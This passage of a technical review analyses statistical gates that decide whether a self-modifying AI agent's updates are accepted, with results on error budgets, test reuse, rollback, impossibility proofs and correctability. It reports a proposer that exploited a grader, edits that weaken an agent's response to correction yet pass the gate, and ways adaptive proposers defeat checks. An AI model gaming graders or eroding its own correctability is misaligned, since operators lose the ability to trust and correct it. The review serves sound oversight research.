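1. tries the candidate on one task that the agent can probably solve, and rejects it if it shows no promise there;
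2. runs both versions on the same tasks with matched random seeds;
3. calculates a lower limit for the gain, at an error level that shrinks with each test;
4. lowers that limit further if the edit has changed the spread of scores or the incumbent's results have been drifting;
5. accepts the edit if the limit is above a small tolerated loss, and otherwise keeps the incumbent;
6. records the decision, the evidence and the budget spent in a certificate.

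The budget can be divided among tests without fixing their number in advance. The first test gets 61% of it and the tenth about 0.5%. The exact schedule matters, because a simpler version with a rounded constant would have exceeded the budget by 69%.

A separate check protects old abilities when the agent changes how often it uses each strategy. It reruns a set of past tasks and compares the new scores with the agent's best past scores on them. This reference is fixed but strict, since some of the best scores were probably lucky. If the estimated loss is too large, the system shrinks the change and tries again, up to five times.

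In its own test on 52 software bugs, the gate for harness edits accepted no edits, yet that run solved 36 bugs while a control with the same configuration solved 29. With its other components combined but without this gate, the system solved 34, and the paper credits those components with a gain of five bugs. Chance could explain that gain, since two runs of the same configuration differed by seven.

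The full system left out the gate because each gate round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the other components combined. Each statistical method in the system has a published proof, but the paper states that the combination has not been proved safe. One assumption is that the operator knows how strongly an edit changes the agent's future data, which is hard to measure.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

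TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues designed, limits the share of bad updates instead of trying to prevent every one. In their main experiment, the limit on the expected share was 30% of accepted updates, and a loss was unacceptable at 10 points or more. Each round works like this:

1. The proposer writes three changes, and the system picks the one that scores best on 20 earlier cases.
2. A language model judges how promising the change is. The gate uses that judgement to set the error level before testing.
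3. The gate draws up to 40 cases from a pool of 200, runs both versions and bets on the results, much as PACE does.
4. It accepts the candidate if its wealth reaches 1 divided by the error level.
5. It deducts the error level, divided by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, from the remaining budget.

The division in the last step keeps the gate from becoming too strict to accept further updates. With 30 rounds and no adjustment by the language model, the first error level is 1%, so the wealth must reach 100 before the gate accepts an update. After three acceptances, the level is 4% and the threshold is 25. The language model can waste the budget by misjudging proposals, but the guarantee still holds.

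TRUST's results were much better than its guarantee. Only 2.8% of the updates it accepted failed to improve the agent, and the agent's largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate. However, the tolerated loss is measured against the previous version, so three updates that each lost 9 points would lose 27 points in total, and none would count as unacceptable. An operator who uses TRUST should also measure losses against a fixed reference.

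TRUST was also sensitive to its settings. In one of the six combinations of benchmark and model, Gao and colleagues varied the tolerated loss:

| Tolerated loss | Final gain | Accepted updates that didn't improve the agent | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | None accepted | 0 points |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 10 points | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
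| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

The starting harness also had planted faults. In one setting, it included an instruction to answer every question with the first title in the text. Repairing faults like that produces large gains that a strict gate can detect, so TRUST might do worse on an agent that already works well.

### How many improvements strict gates forgo

These gates reject most real improvements. The table gives the share of improving proposals that each one rejected.

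| Gate | Experiment | Improving proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | Simulation, best gains of 25 points | 70% |
| SGM | Simulation, best gains of 25 points | 72% |
| Ordinary 5% test | Simulation, best gains of 10 points | 93% |
| SGM | Simulation, best gains of 10 points | 98% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | Questions and coding | over 99% |
| TRUST | Questions and coding | 79% to 89% |
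| Gate with certificates | Software bugs | Unknown; it accepted none |

Nobody checked whether any of the edits that the certificate gate rejected were good, so the gate may not have blocked any good ones. The percentages also overstate the loss when several proposals repair the same fault.

SGM's poor result on questions and coding seems to come mainly from the Hoeffding test, which allows for the noisiest possible results. By the formula Wu and colleagues give, a candidate needs a measured gain above:

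√(2 × ln(1 / error level) / number of cases)

Gao and colleagues gave SGM a generous total error budget of 50%, which set the first error level at about 12.5%. With 40 cases, a candidate still had to gain 32 points in the first round and 52 in the thirtieth. If each case were scored right or wrong, McNemar's test at the same levels would have needed three cases fixed and none broken in the first round, and eight fixed and none broken in the thirtieth. An operator should therefore try a more efficient test before giving up on a shared budget.

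### Fresh cases for confirmation

An error budget relies on every test being fair, and reusing cases can make a test unfair. In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, a greedy gate and its proposer used the same 20 questions for ten rounds. The score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the score was 5.1 points above its starting value after one round, then fell to 2.2 points below it.

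One accepted update stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The agent then retrieved that memory for other questions containing the word "album", which changed the evidence it selected. After this update, the agent scored worse on 13 of the 100 other questions and better on none.

The safest remedy is to confirm each candidate on cases collected after the proposer has finished, as Feng and colleagues' policies do with new patients. But 50 confirmations of 1,540 cases each would need 77,000 cases, and more if they share an error budget, because each test must then meet a stricter significance level. Few operators have that many cases with reliable answers.

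A large hidden pool is a cheaper alternative. Wu and colleagues drew new random samples from about 50,000 images for each test, and some images came up more than once. Even with this reuse, the test remains a valid measure of accuracy on that pool. It can't show whether the agent has become better on the pool than on real work, so the operator still needs separate cases for an occasional audit.

TRUST reuses a small pool of cases and requires stronger evidence to compensate. Its main setting includes a 2-point allowance for reuse, which assumes that a candidate with a true loss of 10 points will still look at least 8 points worse on the reused cases. Gao and colleagues have no method for measuring how large this allowance should be. Hu and Tang found that final scores on 16 reused cases were 13 to 20 points too high under a greedy gate, so 2 points could be far too small an allowance when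 the proposer learns from the same cases.

### Retesting everything accepted so far

A gate can miss many small losses even when their total is easy to detect. If 20 updates each lose half a point, the total loss is 10 points. Detecting one of the half-point losses takes about 12,400 paired cases if 5% of cases are discordant, while detecting the 10-point loss takes only about 120 paired cases, even if 20% are discordant.

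An operator could therefore run a full retest after every ten or twenty updates:

1. Run the incumbent, the first version and the best confirmed version on the whole protected set and on cases that the gate hasn't used.
2. Count breaks against both older versions, with a separate count for safety cases.
3. If the incumbent is worse, test versions from the middle of the series to find where the loss began. Halving the range each time locates one bad update among 20 in about five comparisons.
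4. Remove that update, or return to the version before it, and run the tests again.

The search works well when a single update causes a large loss. If many small updates each contribute to the loss, or it appears only when two updates combine, the operator may have to restore an older version and reintroduce the later updates in groups. Repeated retests also produce false alarms, so they need their own error budget. The operator also has to keep the old versions runnable. If another company retires the underlying model, that may be impossible, and only the stored results will be left for comparison.

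### When rollback justifies a looser gate

Rollback limits how long a bad update can do harm. For the agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, vetoing a 2-point gain cost 600 successes when the next equally good update took 30 days to arrive. Accepting a 2-point loss costs only 140 if the operator reverses it after a week. If every proposal either raises or lowers the success rate by 2 points, accepting a proposal is worthwhile when:

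P(good) × 600 > P(bad) × 140

This holds if at least 19% of proposals are good. If the operator takes 60 days to notice the harm, the agent loses 1,200 successes to a bad update, and at least 67% of proposals must be good. Giving the new version only a tenth of the work for the first week would reduce the loss from 140 successes to 14.

Fast rollback is therefore useful only with fast detection. If the agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks and the operator scores all 7,000 tasks it does each week, comparing two weeks' results would reveal a drop of 2 percentage points about 90% of the time, provided the tasks are similar. Many agents do work that nobody scores, so a small drop can persist for months.

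Restoring the old version may also leave damage behind. Wu and colleagues note that it can't recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed while the search followed a different path. The bad version may have stored notes in memory that still mislead the agent, and a model trained on its outputs keeps what it learned. The operator has to save and restore the memory and the model along with the prompts and code.

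Rolling back an update can't undo some of the harm it has done. It doesn't make a leaked password secret again, recover a deleted file that had no backup, or return money sent to the wrong person. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but people may already have acted on the model's advice. If an update affects actions that can't be reversed, the gate has to be strict before release, however quickly the operator can restore the old version.

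Other harm takes too long to appear. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer checks its predictions against patients' diagnoses over the next 30 months. A worse version could be in use for more than two years before the developer could tell. Its predictions would also influence which patients doctors examine, so the true error rate might never be measurable. Similarly, if an agent loses a backup safeguard, the loss may not show until the operator switches to a weaker model.

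## What no automated gate can guarantee

More test cases, stricter thresholds and regular retests make a gate's mistakes rarer but can't rule them out. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can judge every possible update correctly. Scrivens derives a limit on how many good updates a gate can accept while keeping its total risk small. Each result depends on assumptions that a real gate can partly avoid.

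### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program with a true score, which may depend on everything the program would ever do. The gate is another program that receives the incumbent and a candidate and must always finish with a verdict. No gate can be both sound (accepting only candidates with a higher true score than the incumbent) and complete (accepting every such candidate) for every program.

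The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0. If a perfect gate existed, someone could write a candidate that works like this:

1. It contains a copy of the gate and has access to its own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist.)
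2. It runs the gate on itself, as a proposed replacement for the incumbent.
3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

The theorem still holds if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, when the list contains any. The list could hold one candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by copies of the incumbent. The theorem also covers gates that use randomness. If such a gate were usually right about every pair, a program could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and turn it into a gate that is always right, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate that defeats it harder to write,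 but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

The first theorem is close to one that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if a question about what a program computes is non-trivial, no program can answer it correctly for every program. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that "is this candidate better?" is such a question when the incumbent is fixed. They add the result about picking from a list and an explicit candidate that defeats the gate.

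### Ordinary programs and hostile ones

A proof that some candidate defeats every gate doesn't show how often such candidates will occur. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a gate reads a program written by an AI agent and decides whether it may run. Running the program can show that it breaks a rule such as "never open the safe", but no checking procedure can confirm that a program is safe in every case where it is. For example, a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is safe exactly when the conjecture is true.

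Pérez-Acle then generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but running it for 128 steps missed none of any length. (These figures leave out programs whose safety Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle.) But when each of eight checkers was tested on a program written to defeat it, seven were wrong at every time limit tried. The only one that was right ran the program for the full time limit.

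Random programs are a poor model of an agent's updates, but the contrast suggests that the danger depends mainly on how much the proposer adapts to the gate. A proposer can adapt without seeing the gate's code. The proposer that told its agent never to recalculate Excel formulas had used earlier attempts and scores to find a weakness in the grader.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

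Moser and colleagues recover weaker forms of both guarantees by limiting the work. The gate accepts a fixed number of proposals, stops any that take too long to generate, and gives each candidate a fixed time to finish the test. It can then test every candidate and return one that beats the incumbent within the time limit, if one exists. The self-referential trick fails because a candidate that runs this procedure inside itself can't finish in time.

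This gate measures the time-limited score reliably but may be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always correctly determines what a program does within a time limit must take roughly that long on some programs. Reading the code can be faster, but a checker that always finishes well before the limit must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

The limited score can also rise at every update while the true score falls. Suppose an incumbent solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 20. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, the limited score has risen to 10 and the true score has fallen to 10.

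Counting regressions wouldn't help, because the gate had already marked the lost tasks as failures. There are therefore no negative flips at any step, and even a rule that rejects any update that breaks a passing task would accept all ten. Moser and colleagues constructed this example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But when So and colleagues limited agents to three steps per task, they found something similar, in that removing safeguards raised the score. An operator can look for such losses by occasionally retesting with a much longer time limit.

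### The price of a very low error rate

Scrivens assumes that a gate can make mistakes and sets two conditions for an endless series of updates. The false acceptance rates must have a finite sum, and the acceptance rates for good updates must have an infinite one so that the agent can keep improving. A constant false acceptance rate of 5% violates the first condition because its sum grows without limit. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, which also makes it accept fewer good updates.

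How many fewer depends on how well the evidence separates safe updates from unsafe ones. Suppose the gate sees one score per update, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The separation Δ is the distance between their centres, divided by that spread. If δ is the share of unsafe updates that the gate accepts, the largest share of safe updates it can accept is:

share of safe updates accepted = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

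Φ is the same normal probability function as before, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With Δ = 1 and δ = 5%, Φ⁻¹(δ) is −1.645. Adding Δ gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) is about 26%, so the gate can accept at most 26% of good updates. At δ = 0.1%, it can accept at most about 2%.

Suppose the false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1 over a million updates. The best plan is to set the rate at one in a million for each update, and the acceptance rates for good updates then add up to only 87. If every proposal were good, the gate would accept 87 of them on average. If half were good and half unsafe, it would accept an average of about 44 good updates and 0.5 unsafe ones.

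The shrinking 5% error budget described earlier does even worse if the evidence stays the same. A gate with Δ = 1 would accept an average of only about 0.6 updates in total, even from an endless series of good proposals.

The proof that Scrivens's two demands conflict covers only false acceptance rates that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p above 1. If the rates shrink more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/(n × (ln n)²), the best gate can in principle meet both demands. The limit of 87 is more useful because it applies however the operator divides the risk.

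### More evidence changes the limit

These calculations use the same Δ for every update, but an operator can raise Δ by running more test cases. If the cases are independent, running four times as many doubles Δ. The table starts from a gate with Δ = 1.

| Test cases | Δ | Good updates accepted at δ = 5% | Good updates accepted at δ = 0.1% | Limit for a million updates, total risk of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
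| As before | 1 | 26% | 2% | 87 |
| 4 times as many | 2 | 64% | 14% | about 2,950 |
| 9 times as many | 3 | 91% | 46% | about 40,000 |
| 25 times as many | 5 | almost 100% | 97% | about 600,000 |

A gate that gathers more evidence as the series goes on can meet both of Scrivens's demands. To accept half of all good updates while following the shrinking 5% budget, it needs a separation Δ of 1.96 on the first test and about 7.4 on the millionth. The millionth test needs only about 14 times as many cases as the first. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes the separation stays bounded.

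More test cases help only if unsafe updates differ from safe ones by some minimum amount, Δ, on something the tests measure. If no test gives the agent a chance to leak a password, running the tests 25 times as often will not detect leaks. Repetition also doesn't correct a weak verifier that makes the same mistake every time. And if the proposer learns what the gate checks, its harmful updates may start to resemble good ones, which lowers Δ.

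*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested gates that had much weaker evidence than a gate that runs tests. It trained 18 classifiers to judge changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot, and most of them used the network's weights or summaries of those weights. On three other simulated robots, Δ was only 0.06 to 0.09. At 0.09, a gate that accepts 5% of unsafe changes can accept only about 6% of safe ones, little better than choosing at random.

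Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers failed, but any classifier with a constant error rate above zero fails by definition because its total risk grows without limit. Scrivens also tested three gates that ran the changed controllers in simulation. With the full safety simulation, two of the three accepted no unsafe changes. That simulation also defined which changes counted as safe, so the result is unsurprising, but it shows that the other gates mainly lacked evidence.

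### How far proof can replace testing

Scrivens concludes that gates should verify safety mathematically instead of classifying updates. The proposed method works on a model's weights:

1. Start with a version that is safe in a fixed set of situations, and measure its margin m, such as its smallest distance from an obstacle.
2. Find a number L that limits how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights.
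3. Accept any candidate whose weights are less than m/L away from the starting version.

If L is correct, no accepted candidate can use up the margin, so the gate makes no false acceptances in those situations. The check takes almost no computation.

In the main test, a robot controller with 240 weights had a margin of 0.326 and an L of 44.57, so the gate accepted changes of up to 0.0073. It accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had judged. In a separate comparison at the original size, the gate accepted no changes.

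The proof also avoids an assumption behind the limit on classifiers. That limit requires safe and unsafe updates to overlap everywhere, so that any rule that accepts some safe updates also accepts some unsafe ones. The assumption fails in the region around the starting version, which contains only safe updates. Whether a gate can identify an entirely safe region therefore matters more than whether it uses proof or testing.

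The operator has to run the full safety test on a new version and draw a new region around it to go further. This raised the controller's performance by about 10% over ten regions. But when Scrivens added obstacles near a simulated robot arm, the margin in a typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, leaving almost no room for change. One of the five runs accepted six unsafe versions, presumably because L was only an estimate.

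The method is even more limited for language models. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, the calculated value of L allows only about two training steps before the next full test. With an estimated L, about three quarters of 200 fine-tuning steps on Qwen2.5-7B needed no new test. The model failed the safety test, a set of 50 adversarial prompts, 20 of the 49 times the gate ran it, and the final model also failed. Either some step inside a supposedly safe region did harm, or training continued after a failed test.

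This kind of proof covers only the property and situations that someone has specified. It also has no obvious equivalent for a harness, because changing one word of a prompt can change an agent's behaviour completely.

An operator can't certify that an agent is better in every situation, so any claim about a gate should state what the gate tests and for how long. Over a long series of updates, a gate needs stricter thresholds, and it also needs more evidence per update or it will reject almost everything. If an action must never happen, blocking it when the agent attempts it is safer than relying on a prediction made when the gate accepted the update. Pérez-Acle points out that a monitor that blocks actions this way avoids the impossibility result, because it changes what the program can do instead of judging the program in advance.

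### Keeping the agent correctable

Even a perfect test of present behaviour might miss a change in how an agent responds to later corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a gate should protect an agent's ability to learn from correction, which they call teachability. Operators will discover mistakes and change the rules after an update, so a safe agent has to behave acceptably now and still be able to learn from their corrections later.

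An agent that edits its own learning process could lose the capacity to be corrected if it loses the concepts it needs to understand a correction, gives feedback less weight, or starts rejecting the updates that would make it correctable again. This can happen without the agent intending it. If corrections tend to lower the score it optimises, an edit that weakens their effect can raise that score and pass the gate.

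Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if the capacity of all the models it could reach, taken together, stays below a fixed limit. They measure capacity by the largest number of examples for which those models can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Without a limit, an agent could fit each correction as an exception and never learn the general rule.

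Their two-gate rule accepts an update only if it passes both of these checks:

- **Validation:** the error rate on separate cases falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε limits the measurement error for every model in the permitted family and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- **Capacity:** the new model belongs to a family fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

With high probability, each accepted update then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30% and can't fall below 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 updates. The guarantee assumes that the agent's work doesn't change and that the agent can't edit the gate.

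The rule needs far too many validation cases for most agents. Ignoring constant factors, a family with a capacity of 1,000 needs about 400,000 cases to bring ε to 5 points, and language models have much larger capacities. The capacity limit also guards only against the range of models growing too large. An agent that has lost plasticity has the opposite problem and could easily satisfy the limit, so the 2026 paper also proposes a minimum level of correctability.

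The direct evidence for the argument is weak. Wang, Dorchen and Jin trained small models on an artificial classification task, stopping some at a fixed limit and training others further. They then gave both groups the same correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the correction | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Gain from the correction, in points | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
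| Accuracy on correction cases afterwards | 62.9% ± 4.4 | 62.0% ± 4.1 |

The differences point in the predicted direction but are much smaller than the variation between runs. The models also didn't modify themselves; one group trained for longer. Wang, Dorchen and Jin present the experiment as an illustration. Research on loss of plasticity provides better evidence that the underlying problem exists, though it doesn't show that self-improving agents select for it.

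An operator who keeps old versions of an agent can return to one that still learns, and an agent with frozen weights can be corrected by editing its prompt. The argument therefore matters most for a long series of weight updates, where returning to an old version would discard a lot of progress. It could also apply to a harness if hundreds of accumulated rules make the agent ignore a new one.

A gate can test for this by giving copies of the incumbent and the candidate the same correction, such as a new refund policy, and comparing how much each improves on new cases that depend on it. Operators check for lost plasticity in much the same way. A few corrections of different kinds would be better than one, and the proposer shouldn't see them in advance. For weight updates, each test requires a short training run, so testing may be practical only during a periodic retest.
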